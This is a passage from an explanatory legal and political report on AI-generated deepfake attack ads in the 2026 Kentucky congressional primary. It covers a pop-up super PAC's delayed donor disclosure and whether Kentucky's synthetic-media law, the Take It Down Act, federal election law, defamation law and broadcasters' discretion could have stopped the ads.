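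| April 15 | The PAC files its first quarterly report | No income and no spending |
| April 17–28 | Tamarack Aspen gives $1.8 million in three gifts | Nothing |
| May 4–18 | Tamarack Aspen gives $3.2 million in five gifts | Nothing |
| May 7 | The pre-primary report is due | Nothing, because the PAC does not file it |
| May 19 | Gallrein wins the primary | Nothing |
| June 3 | The PAC files the pre-primary report | Tamarack Aspen's name and its April gifts |
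| June 10 | The PAC files its next report | The May gifts |

The PAC's blank April 15 report was accurate because it covered the period to March 31, and the first gift arrived on April 1. If Tamarack Aspen had sent the money one day earlier, the PAC would have had to name the donor in that report, more than a month before the primary. When the PAC filed the report, it had already received $1.7 million and committed nearly all of it to advertising.

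Watchdog groups call such organizations "pop-up" super PACs. They register shortly before an election and time their fundraising so that the first report that names donors comes out after people have voted. This timing is not in itself illegal. In May, NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties* described another, Lead Left PAC, which also used a Staples mailbox.

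The pre-primary report is meant partly to limit this tactic, but Kentucky 4th PAC filed its report 27 days late. The report listed five April contributions totaling $3,500,750.

The spending notices list who received the money, but the form has no place for who supplied it. In its April 17 notice, Kentucky 4th PAC named Gallrein as its target and listed two companies it had paid, Up On Air Buying for television and Hello Lamp Media for mail.

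### What a report filed on time would have shown

If the PAC had met the May 7 deadline, voters would have read that Tamarack Aspen, Inc., of Dallas, Texas, had given it $3.5 million. A super PAC has to list the person or organization that gave it money, but not that organization's own donors. Readers who looked up Tamarack Aspen would have found an eight-week-old Delaware corporation, a lawyer's name and a FedEx store. They could look up the funders of America 21 because it was a PAC that filed its own reports.

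The report would also have left out nearly half of the money, because Tamarack Aspen gave the other $3.2 million after the reporting period ended on April 29.

An on-time report would still have been useful. Voters would have known that almost the whole campaign came from one brand-new organization with an out-of-state address, a reason to be skeptical of its ads. Reporters would have had 12 days to call Berner, search the Delaware records and ask Massie whether he knew who was behind the organization. Gallrein's supporters might have made an issue of it, much as Massie did with Singer and Adelson.

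Stephen Voss, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, told NOTUS that ads become more provocative and less truthful when outside groups pay for them, especially with money that is hard to trace. He argued that parties and candidates have to protect their reputations, while a "fly-by-night campaign group" does not. His argument fits Kentucky 4th PAC, which put out an unlabeled deepfake and emptied its account within three months of registering. It fits MAGA KY less well, because that group made the hotel ad even though Trump's advisers ran it and the public knew its main donors. With more donor disclosure, voters would have known whom to blame for the ads, but it might not have changed their content.

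### The Campaign Legal Center's complaints

The Campaign Legal Center filed two complaints with the FEC against Kentucky 4th PAC and Backus. The FEC has not ruled on the allegations in either complaint, and neither the PAC nor Tamarack Aspen is known to have answered them publicly.

In the first complaint, dated June 1, Campaign Legal Center alleged that the PAC had broken the law by not filing the pre-primary report. The PAC filed the report two days later. The facts are hardly in dispute, but the PAC could argue that it didn't have to file. FEC rules require a pre-primary report for spending that a group has not "previously disclosed", and the PAC had listed its ads in the spending notices. Campaign Legal Center anticipated this defense in its complaint and argued that the phrase refers to regular reports. Otherwise, a super PAC could avoid the pre-primary report by filing the notices,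 which the law requires anyway and which don't name donors. Campaign Legal Center's reading seems better, and the FEC has previously pursued super PACs for missing the same kind of report.

The second complaint, dated June 9, adds Tamarack Aspen and its unknown funders as respondents. It makes a more serious accusation, that Tamarack Aspen was a straw donor, meaning a person or company that gives money in its own name on behalf of someone else. The Campaign Legal Center accuses the unknown funders of making a contribution in another person's name, Tamarack Aspen of knowingly letting them use its name, and the PAC of knowingly accepting the contribution. Federal law forbids all three. The complaint covers only the $3.5 million given in April, because the PAC did not report the May gifts until June 10.

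Tamarack Aspen was less than three weeks old when it made its first gift of almost a million dollars, and it had no known activity that could have earned the money. Someone else almost certainly supplied it.

The evidence does not quite prove a violation, though. A donor who supports a nonprofit's general work is not making a straw donation whenever the nonprofit gives to a super PAC. The funders would have broken the law if they gave Tamarack Aspen the money so that it would contribute to the PAC. That could be hard to show for an established organization, but Tamarack Aspen has no other known work to support, and its gifts matched the PAC's bills, so an innocent explanation would need evidence that nobody has offered. The case against the PAC also depends on what it knew. The Campaign Legal Center argues that a committee could hardly be unaware of where all of its money came from, which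 is plausible but would need to be confirmed from bank records and correspondence.

To open an investigation, the FEC only has to find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, a preliminary threshold that doesn't require much proof.

Penalties in earlier cases varied widely. In 2017 the American Conservative Union and others agreed to pay $350,000 after the group, a 501(c)(4), had passed $1.71 million to a super PAC. In 2022 Joseph Fuentes-Fernandez, a political operative, got 14 months in prison after he admitted setting up two shell nonprofits to hide the donors to his own super PAC. The Justice Department, which prosecuted him, could bring charges in a case like this one without waiting for the FEC, but it has announced none over the Kentucky money.

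A more recent precedent is less favorable to the Campaign Legal Center, which acknowledges it in a footnote. In 2024, four FEC commissioners declined to treat a group of contributions from limited liability companies as straw donations, and instead saw them as failures to attribute the money correctly on the forms. That reasoning does not directly apply to Tamarack Aspen, because it is a nonprofit corporation, but a lawyer for the PAC would probably cite it.

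### Could the Federal Election Commission act?

When the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaints, the FEC could not legally open an investigation. The commission has six seats and needs at least four members to approve enforcement actions, issue advisory opinions or hold a meeting. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican left later that year, leaving only two commissioners, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

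The FEC's staff kept publishing financial reports and flagging missing information, which is why Kentucky 4th PAC's filings are available. But there was no prospect of a penalty before the primary or the November general election, and super PACs that missed a deadline in 2026 knew this. Whether that influenced Kentucky 4th PAC is unknown.

The FEC was close to regaining a quorum in December. On December 1, a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On the morning of December 7, the full Senate was expected to confirm them that evening (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

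Their confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so all four would have to agree, and the commission has a long history of deadlock. Broussard and Lindenbaum were among the four commissioners who signed the 2024 decision on limited liability companies.

Even a cooperative commission would be slow to reach the Kentucky complaints because it would start with a backlog of more than 300 cases. About a third of those are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, while the limit for Tamarack Aspen's gifts does not expire until spring 2031.

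## Did the ads break Kentucky's law on AI in election messages?

The ads probably didn't break the law. Since March 2025, Kentucky law has let a candidate shown in a deepfake ask a court to order the ad's sponsor to add an AI label, but it doesn't forbid anyone to make or broadcast the deepfake. The law excludes most advertising by independent groups and may not cover races for Congress. If it did apply, Gallrein had a better case against Kentucky 4th PAC than Massie had against MAGA KY, because the battlefield ad had no apparent label. Neither candidate is known to have sued.

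### What the law lets a candidate do

The law is part of a bill that mostly concerns the use of AI by state agencies. The governor signed it on March 24, 2025, according to the legislative record in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 4* (2025), and it took effect immediately because lawmakers had declared an emergency. Its election provisions added some definitions to KRS 117.001 and created a right to sue in a new section, KRS 117.322. (KRS stands for Kentucky Revised Statutes.)

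The version of KRS 117.322 in force during the primary, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*, lets a candidate sue when an election message alters his "appearance, action, or speech" using synthetic media. The statute defines synthetic media, roughly, as a realistic but false audio or video recording of an identifiable person, made with AI and without that person's consent. The candidate sues the sponsor, meaning whoever paid for the message, in the circuit court of his home county. He must prove the use of synthetic media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

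If he wins, the court can issue an injunction requiring the sponsor to add a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, placed where viewers are likely to notice it. A sponsor who has already included one has a complete defense. The section doesn't let the court take the ad off the air or award damages, though the candidate can still bring other claims, such as defamation. The court may also make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, so a candidate who sued and lost could have to pay the super PAC's lawyers.

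Only a depicted candidate can sue under this section. Trump appears in the battlefield ad, but he was not running for office. Ocasio-Cortez and Omar could hardly have sued either, because plaintiffs must file in the county where they live and neither woman lives in Kentucky.

A sponsor who disobeys a labeling order can face criminal penalties, although WKMS reported that the law has none. The sponsor faces the same penalty as someone who leaves the "paid for by" notice off a political ad. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Penalties* for campaign finance violations, doing so knowingly is a Class D felony, which carries one to five years in prison. The law has no criminal penalties for making or airing a deepfake.

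The law exposes television stations and websites to little liability. A medium that carries an ad is liable if it disobeys a court order, if it removes the sponsor's label and fails to fix this when notified, or if it edits the ad in a way that turns it into synthetic media. The last two rules don't apply to licensed broadcasters when they carry messages subject to the federal statute on candidates' airtime. Websites keep their immunity under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally shields them from liability for what other people post.

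Lawmakers have since narrowed the rule on editing ads. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's version of KRS 117.322 that took effect on July 15, 2026, a medium is liable for altering an ad only if it acts "with intent to deceive or mislead". The change was part of a bill of several hundred pages, the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to revenue measures and declaring an emergency* (2026), whose title does not mention elections. The change would not have affected the Massie and Gallrein ads, since nobody accused a station of altering them.

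### What the House took out of the bill

The state Senate first passed a much stronger bill. The February 28, 2025 text of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Senate Bill SB4* (2025) would have let a candidate ask a court to prohibit publication of the fake and sue for damages. Election officers could have sued too. The bill covered still images as well as recordings, and it applied to messages in newspapers and the mail.

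The House removed all of this in a substitute that the legislature's summary describes mainly as redefining terms and making technical changes. The Senate accepted the substitute the same day, March 13. But even the earlier, stronger version excluded independent expenditures, so it might not have helped Massie or Gallrein.

### Who voted against it, and why?

The House passed the bill 86–10, and the Senate gave it final approval 33–4, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *vote history* (2025). WKMS described the opponents as a few Republicans, largely from the party's "liberty wing", the libertarian-leaning faction that includes Massie. But at least one opponent, Representative Ashley Tackett Laferty, was a Democrat. Most of the opponents' reasons are unknown, and since the bill was mainly about state agencies, they may not have objected to its election rules.

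Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Senate passes bill that would regulate the state government’s use* (2025) reported that State Senator Gex Williams, a Republican from Verona in Boone County, supported much of the bill but thought its election sections infringed the free speech of candidates and ordinary social media users. He was also troubled by the exceptions. He proposed an amendment to delete the election sections, but the Senate kept them and passed the bill. The bill's sponsor, Senator Amanda Mays Bledsoe, defended them as a safeguard for "election integrity".

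A year earlier, Williams had voted against Mays Bledsoe's first attempt, Senate Bill 131, for what sounds like the opposite reason. *Kentucky bill takes narrow aim at deepfakes in political campaigns* (James, 2024) quoted him as saying that the bill would not protect candidates from deepfakes, because these would come from "somebody who's an independent expenditure". His two complaints are fairly consistent, since he thought the legislature was restricting candidates and private citizens while leaving the most likely offenders alone. As he predicted, independent spenders made the ads in 2026.

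### Does the law cover ads by super PACs?

KRS 117.322 applies only to an "electioneering communication". (Federal law uses the same words for something different.) The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for chapter*, the text of KRS 117.001 that took effect in March 2025, defines this as a message that:

- is distributed electronically, for example by television, radio or internet
- unambiguously refers to a candidate for "any state, county, city, or district office", or to a ballot measure
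- goes out within 45 days before a primary or regular election
- reaches voters who can vote in that election.

Most of the law's exceptions protect news and editorials, but one exempts any message that is "a contribution or independent expenditure as defined in KRS 121.015".

That section is part of the state's campaign finance law. Justia's *Definitions for chapter* (2025) defines the term much as federal law does, as uncoordinated spending on a message that "expressly advocates" a candidate's election or defeat. Kentucky 4th PAC described its own spending against Gallrein that way in its reports to the FEC. If a Kentucky judge agreed, the labeling law would not apply to the battlefield ad, and the same would go for MAGA KY's hotel ad.

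The exception appears deliberate. Senate Bill 131, in the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to elections* (2024), contained almost the same one. Mays Bledsoe said that bill "doesn't stop people from, on the side, doing their own thing", and that she had tailored it to existing campaign law. The bill never became law, but she kept the exception when she tried again.

A candidate could argue that the labeling law applies because the ads were not express advocacy. None of the narration that journalists quoted tells anyone how to vote. If the complete ads didn't either, they might not be independent expenditures under the state definition, regardless of what the groups called them in their federal reports. This reading would have the odd result that a super PAC could avoid the labeling law by adding "vote against Massie" to the end of its deepfake.

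### Does it cover a race for Congress?

The other obstacle is the phrase "state, county, city, or district office", which lawmakers kept unchanged from the 2024 bill. Massie and Gallrein were running to represent a congressional district, so their lawyers could argue that they were seeking a district office. The lawyers could add that KRS 117.322 lets a candidate for "any elected office" sue.

The narrower reading is more convincing. Every other office in the list is a state or local one, so it makes sense to read "district" as a reference to seats such as those on a school board. The same phrase appears throughout the campaign finance definitions, where "candidate" generally means someone seeking a "nonfederal public office". Kentucky lawmakers used broader wording for the "paid for by" requirement in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Identification of contributors and advertisers*, which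 covers ads about candidates for "any public office". The words "any elected office" in KRS 117.322 don't settle the matter, because a candidate can use that section only against an electioneering communication, and the definition of that term contains the narrower list.

No court is known to have ruled on the point, so it remains open. But a US House candidate would probably lose.

The two obstacles also interact. If "candidate" in the campaign finance law means only a nonfederal candidate, then an ad attacking Massie cannot be an independent expenditure under that law, and the exception for independent expenditures would not apply to it. Massie could have argued that Congress counts as a "district office" in the election chapter but not as an office covered by the campaign finance chapter. Each chapter has its own definitions, so the wording could support this reading. But super PACs would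 then have to label their deepfakes in congressional races and not in races for the Kentucky legislature, and it is hard to believe that the legislature wanted that.

A spokesperson for the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, told WKMS that the campaigns could file a civil complaint in circuit court if they believed the ads violated the law. The spokesperson described the procedure accurately but did not say whether the law covered the ads.

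The Kentucky General Assembly passed a large elections bill, HB 139, as an emergency measure in its 2026 session. A lawyer preparing a case would have had to check whether it changed any of these definitions.

### Could federal law override the state's rule?

Suppose a judge decided that the Kentucky law did reach congressional races. A super PAC could then reply that federal law displaces it.

The Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have not applied that phrase literally, which would override nearly every state rule about congressional elections. Under FEC regulations, federal law overrides state rules on the registration of political committees, the reporting of their finances, and limits on contributions and spending. States can still run elections and punish fraud in them. A rule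 requiring AI labels does not clearly belong to either group.

The super PAC would argue that the label is one more disclosure requirement for federal political ads, which already have to carry a notice of who paid for them. That argument would have some support. In Advisory Opinion 2012-10, the FEC concluded that federal law displaced New Hampshire's disclosure requirement for certain telephone surveys when the surveys were about federal candidates. In *Bunning v. Kentucky* (1994), a federal appeals court stopped Kentucky from investigating a poll paid for by the campaign of Jim Bunning, who then held this House seat.

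The candidate would answer that an AI label describes how the footage was made and has nothing to do with money. Federal law also requires no AI label that could conflict with the state's rule. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that more than 30 states have passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, while federal law does not yet regulate such ads. On the candidate's view, Kentucky's rule is closer to a law against fraud.

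Both arguments are reasonable. The super PAC's is probably a little stronger because of the 2012 FEC opinion, though that opinion does not bind a Kentucky court. The uncertainty gives a judge another reason to read "district office" narrowly, since that reading avoids the conflict with federal law.

### How would the law apply to each ad?

If a candidate got past all of those objections, the court would have to look at the ads themselves.

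| Requirement | Hotel ad (against Massie) | Battlefield ad (against Gallrein) |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic message to voters in the district | Met | Met |
| Within 45 days of the primary | Met | Met for any showing from April 4 |
| About a candidate for a covered office | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Not an independent expenditure | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Realistic but false recording made with AI | Probably met | Probably met, most clearly in the rally scene |
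| No clear and conspicuous AI label | Disputed | Apparently met |

Both sponsors could argue that their ads fall outside the law's definition of synthetic media, which covers only recordings manipulated using "generative adversarial network techniques". To engineers, a generative adversarial network is a pair of AI models trained against each other, where one makes fakes and the other tries to detect them. Many newer video generators use a different method, called diffusion, and neither group has disclosed which tools it used. The House also deleted the words "or other digital technology", which would have covered other digital methods.

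The objection would probably fail, because the statute defines "generative adversarial network" much more loosely than engineers do. Its definition covers any machine learning model that relies on neural networks to generate data and improve its predictions, which is broad enough to include a diffusion model. The House's deletion would then mainly exclude fakes made with ordinary editing software.

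The definition also requires that the fake leave a fundamentally different impression from the "unaltered, original version" of the recording. That test suits a real speech with some words changed, but the hotel dinner and the flight from battle have no original version because the makers invented both scenes. The wording gives a sponsor some basis to argue that the law doesn't cover them. A judge would have good reason to reject that argument, since it would exempt the most complete fabrications and cover only partial ones.

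#### The battlefield ad

The ad alters Gallrein's "action" in the ordinary sense, because he didn't run from a rally or a battle. Kentucky 4th PAC's best defense would have been that the footage isn't "realistic", and its lawyers would surely have quoted Herd's remark about a cartoon. That argument might have worked for the foxhole scene, but less well for the rally scene, which is more plausible.

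WKMS found no apparent AI label, so the PAC would have had no disclosure to rely on. Without a label, Gallrein would have had to prove that the PAC used AI. He might also have had trouble establishing whom to sue, because the statute treats the original source of the money as the sponsor when the group that pays for an ad is acting as an agent for someone else. That source could have been Tamarack Aspen, whose name was not yet public, or the people behind it. Gallrein could have sued the PAC and left it to explain where its money came from, and that information might have been more useful to him than a label.

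#### The hotel ad

Massie could easily have proved the use of AI, because MAGA KY disclosed it in the label. The dispute would have been over whether small white letters at the bottom of the screen are "clear and conspicuous" and "likely to be noticed". The statute sets no minimum size, duration or contrast, and does not require the narrator to read the label aloud.

MAGA KY could point out that its label is in plain English, appears in the ad itself, and says what the law requires. Reporters noticed it and transcribed it. Massie could answer that voters, unlike reporters, see an ad only briefly between programs. The requirement that viewers be likely to notice the label favors him, because viewers can miss a legible label. But he had the burden of proof on at least part of the question. KRS 117.001 excludes properly labeled content from the definition of synthetic media, so MAGA KY could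 have argued that Massie had to prove the label inadequate.

A judge who watched the ad could reasonably have ruled for either side. Massie could have won at most a larger label under this section.

#### Satire

The word "satirical" in MAGA KY's label gave the group no special protection, because the Kentucky statute has no exception for satire. Wiley Rein found that states generally permit deepfakes used as satire or parody, and that courts had recently overturned laws in California and Hawaii for lacking such an exemption. MAGA KY could have raised the same constitutional objection in Kentucky, although a labeling requirement restricts speech less than a ban does. Satire could still matter, because a joke that no reasonable person could mistake for real footage may not be "realistic" enough to count as synthetic media. That would be hard to argue for the hotel ad, which imitates security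 footage.

### Why suing would have gained them little

Marjorie Taylor Greene urged Massie to sue over the hotel ad, but there is no report that he did. He had two weeks between the ad's release and the primary. The statute encourages courts to decide these cases quickly but sets no deadline, and MAGA KY could have raised several preliminary objections before the court considered the size of the label's lettering. Gallrein had more time and a stronger case on the label, but his side wanted an apology and the removal of the ad, neither of which was available under KRS 117.322.

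Candidates elsewhere were also slow to go to court. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, described the litigation as only beginning in October, five months after the Kentucky primary. That month, CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) covered a dispute over an ad depicting Cathy Kipp, who is clearly a state officeholder because she serves in Colorado's legislature.

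## Could federal law or the broadcasters have stopped the ads?

Federal law gave the candidates no practical way to stop either ad before the primary, but television stations could have refused to run them. Stations have to accept a candidate's own ad without changing it, but they can turn down an ad from a super PAC. There is no report that anyone asked a station to drop either ad. Most of the public argument was about a federal law on sexual images, which doesn't cover the hotel ad and has nothing to do with the battlefield ad.

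### Did the hotel ad violate the Take It Down Act?

Marjorie Taylor Greene argued that it did. The Daily Beast quoted her as writing that the law bans publishing intimate images of non-consenting adults, "including AI-generated imagery". Her summary is fair but leaves out the law's definition of an intimate image.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult without that person's consent. A digital forgery is an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. For the meaning of "intimate visual depiction", the Act refers to an older statute, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. To qualify, an image has to show at least one of these:

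- a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered female nipple
- bodily sexual fluids on, or coming from, a person's body
- a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct

The scenes that reporters described in the hotel ad show nothing that the law's definition covers. The ad implies that Massie and the two congresswomen go to a room together, but it doesn't show what happens there, and the definition depends on what an image shows. WKMS called it unclear whether the ad fit the law, but under the law's text it almost certainly did not.

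If the ad had been more explicit, prosecutors would have had to prove that what it depicted was "not a matter of public concern". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) traces that phrase to First Amendment cases, in which public concern includes any political or social matter of interest to the community. MAGA KY would have argued that its ad was about a congressman's loyalty to his party. The offense covers only online publication, so it would not have applied to the television broadcasts.

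Greene urged Massie to sue, but the Act doesn't let individuals sue. Federal prosecutors bring criminal cases under it, and a conviction carries up to two years in prison. A 2022 law does let people sue over intimate images, but the definition above comes from that law, so Massie would have had the same problem. The Congressional Research Service says courts have not settled whether the 2022 law covers AI-generated images.

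#### The platforms' duty to remove images

The Act also requires social media sites and similar platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. It has set up a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026).

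Platforms had a year to prepare for the duty, which began on May 19, 2026, the day of the Kentucky primary. They therefore had no obligation under the Act during the two weeks when the hotel ad could affect votes. They could have waited until after the result to respond to a request made on primary morning.

Massie, Ocasio-Cortez and Omar could each have made a removal request after that date, but the platforms could have refused because the ad contains no intimate image. It is also slightly uncertain whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act has separate offenses for intimate images and digital forgeries, while the removal part mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service gives arguments for both readings. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image, so platforms probably have to remove both.

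#### How Massie voted

Massie and Eric Burlison of Missouri cast the only votes against the Act when the House passed it 409–2 on April 28, 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). Greene, Ocasio-Cortez and Omar voted for it, and Ocasio-Cortez was a co-sponsor. Massie considered the bill "ripe for abuse", according to *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump* (Caldwell, 2025).

Greene was urging Massie to rely on a law he had tried to defeat. Her reading would have given him some grounds for saying he had been right to oppose it, because it stretched a law about sexual images to cover an attack ad with no nudity. In the complaints that reporters quoted, Massie called the ad deceptive and defamatory and did not mention the Act.

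### Posing as a candidate and lying about one

Federal campaign law bans "fraudulent misrepresentation" in section 30124 of title 52 of the U.S. Code. The ban applies to people who pretend to speak for a campaign, so a deepfake of a candidate does not by itself violate it.

The section has two parts. The first bars federal candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. The second applies to everyone, but bars only posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

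Gallrein's campaign would have been posing as Massie if it had phoned voters with a clone of his voice, presented the call as coming from Massie's campaign, and announced that he was quitting. The hotel ad told a false story about Massie but wasn't presented as coming from him. MAGA KY was not a candidate or, as far as anyone has shown, a candidate's agent. The same goes for Kentucky 4th PAC and its ad about Gallrein, and neither ad is reported to have asked for money.

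In 2023 and 2024, the FEC considered whether the ban could apply more broadly. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to declare that candidates break the law when they use deliberately deceptive AI content about an opponent without a clear label. The request has some logic, because someone who makes a fake video of an opponent giving a speech is, in a sense, speaking as that opponent. The request drew more than 2,000 comments. In September 2024, the commission declined to write new rules, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

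The Federal Election Commission instead issued a one-page statement, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024). It describes the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation as "technology neutral", so posing as a candidate is illegal whether done with AI or a forged signature. The statement is not binding and created no new duties. An AI-generated lie about a candidate remained as legal under this section of the law as a lie in a leaflet.

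The FEC's chairman at the time gave a fuller explanation in the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, citing two older cases that show how the commission had applied the law. In 2000, a Republican House candidate in California mailed a letter attacking her Democratic opponent on what looked like the stationery of the Orange County Democrats. Her campaign identified itself only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the commission found reason to believe that she had broken the law. In the other case, from 1993, a "satirical" Republican mailer attributed false statements to a candidate but correctly identified who had sent it. The commission found no violation.

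Both Kentucky ads resemble the 1993 mailer more than the California letter. Even Public Citizen's proposal would not have covered them, because the first part of the ban applies only to candidates and their agents. Public Citizen acknowledged that no FEC rule based on this section could deal with deepfakes by outside groups. The commission also had no quorum in May 2026, so it could not have opened a case.

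Cooksey argued that faked pictures were nothing new in American politics. He cited a 1950 mailer from the staff of Senator Joseph McCarthy, which combined two photographs to show Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland talking with Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. Tydings lost his seat. The hotel ad likewise shows an invented meeting between a politician and people his voters dislike. The comparison supports Cooksey's point that the tactic is old, but it does little to show that the law deals with it adequately.

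### Could either candidate have sued for defamation?

Cooksey thought a deepfake of an opponent was closer to defamation, which state courts handle. Massie called the hotel ad defamatory, but he is not known to have sued over it. Kentucky generally allows a year to file libel and slander claims, so he would have until about May 2027.

A politician who sues for defamation over an ad must prove that it was false and harmful, and also that the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this requirement for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It also applies to candidates, so it would cover Gallrein.

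In most political cases this is the hardest thing to prove, because the speaker can usually claim to have believed the accusation. MAGA KY could not claim that, because it had made up the dinner and the hotel visit and had labeled the ad as AI-generated.

Massie would have had difficulty meeting a different requirement, that viewers could reasonably take the ad as stating a fact. The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake liquor advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom said it was a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the story, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award, holding that a public figure cannot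 recover damages for distress caused by a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

MAGA KY's lawyers would have relied on that decision, because the group's ad also told a sexual story about a public figure, imitated another kind of publication and had a small disclaimer at the bottom. Massie's lawyers would have answered that viewers could far more easily believe that a married congressman took two women to a hotel, particularly when shown what looks like security footage of the visit, than believe the story about Falwell in an outhouse.

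The satire defense also complicates the question of actual malice. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court considered a newspaper's spoof in which officials jailed a child over a book report. Every satirist knows that the story is invented, so the court asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that reasonable readers would take the piece as fact. A Kentucky court would not have to follow the Texas ruling. If it did, Massie would need evidence of what MAGA KY expected viewers to believe, and the group's internal messages might be more important than the ad.

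Gallrein's claim would have been weaker. The most damaging part of the battlefield ad was the foxhole scene, which few viewers could have mistaken for real footage. The rally scene is more believable, but leaving a rally in a hurry is hardly disgraceful. A court would probably have treated "tucked his tail and ran" as a colorful opinion about his politics.

Massie therefore had a plausible but far from certain defamation case, and it could not have helped him before the vote. Such suits take months or years, and a plaintiff who wins usually receives damages. American courts very rarely order someone to stop speaking before a trial has established that the speech is unlawful.

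### What could the television stations have done?

The stations could have stopped airing the ads within a day. They would not have had that option with a candidate's own ad, because section 315 of the Communications Act forbids stations to censor an ad that a legally qualified candidate or his campaign has paid for. If Massie's campaign had made the battlefield ad with Massie in it, a station that sold him the time would have had to run it unchanged. Because stations can't censor such ads, they are immune from civil liability for what the ads contain.

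Neither rule applies to attack ads from outside groups, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising* explains. A station can reject a super PAC's ad because it is false, tasteless or likely to cause legal trouble. If the station runs the ad, both it and the sponsor can be liable for defamation.

That risk grows once somebody has told the station that an ad is false, because the station can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the ad. Campaigns therefore have their lawyers send stations cease-and-desist letters. Oxenford (2024), in *Broadcasters Should Evaluate Attack Ads for Liability Concerns*, told stations to expect such letters in the last weeks before an election. Candidates sometimes do sue. According to Broadcast Law Blog, Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, sued television stations that had kept running an ad with a misleadingly edited clip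 of him. A station has to pay for its defense even if it wins, according to the blog.

Kentucky campaigns knew about this tactic. In March 2026, a lawyer for Representative Andy Barr, who was running for the Senate, wrote to every broadcast and cable station in the state about a conventional ad from a PAC supporting his opponent Nate Morris. The Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart 'patently false' Kentucky Senate ad* (2026) reported that Barr threatened legal action unless the stations stopped running the ad.

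No similar letter about the Massie or Gallrein ads is publicly known, and no station in Cincinnati, Louisville or Lexington is known to have pulled either ad, though someone may have made a private request. It is also unclear which stations carried the ads. WKMS reported that MAGA KY's first ads in 2025 were due to run in the Cincinnati and Louisville markets, and the district's geography makes those the obvious places to buy time again. Gallrein's side publicly demanded that Massie take down the battlefield ad, but did not address that demand to the stations, which could have dropped it.

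A case in Tennessee that summer suggests a letter might have stopped the ads. Lawyers for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, demanded in late July that a nonprofit called the American Exceptionalism Institute withdraw an AI-generated attack ad. By the next day, the cable company Comcast and the advertising firm Viamedia had pulled it, Blackburn's spokesperson told Nashville Scene. Her lawyers could also cite a Tennessee law on deepfakes in political advertising, and they asked a prosecutor to investigate.

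Massie would have had a reasonable argument to make to a station manager, since the hotel ad showed a married man in an affair that everybody involved agreed was fictional. The manager would have had to weigh that against the ad's label, the satire defense and the income from one of the biggest advertisers in the race. Some stations might have refused the ad while others kept it. Gallrein's threat of a lawsuit would have been weaker, but he could have pointed out that the battlefield ad had no apparent label.

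### Would a federal label rule have helped?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed in July 2024 requiring stations to disclose when a political ad contains AI-generated content. The commissioners voted 3–2 to seek comment on the proposal. It was broader than most state laws, which concern deceptive uses of AI. The law firm Pillsbury noted that it would apply to any use of AI in a political ad.

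The FCC never turned the proposal into a rule. In March 2026, Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* reported that efforts by the FCC, the FEC and Congress had produced no national rules. A change is unlikely under the current FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he described the proposal as an attempt to impose new controls on political speech shortly before an election. According to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*, he also called it "a recipe for chaos" because it would cover television and radio but not the internet.

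In October 2026 the FCC was considering a looser rule for political robocalls. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked it to let political groups make unsolicited calls to cellphones using AI-generated voices.

The 2024 proposal would have required stations to add a disclosure to the battlefield ad, but it would have done little about the hotel ad, which already had one. Carr's complaint about the internet was fair, since voters could watch both ads online.

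### The online platforms' own rules

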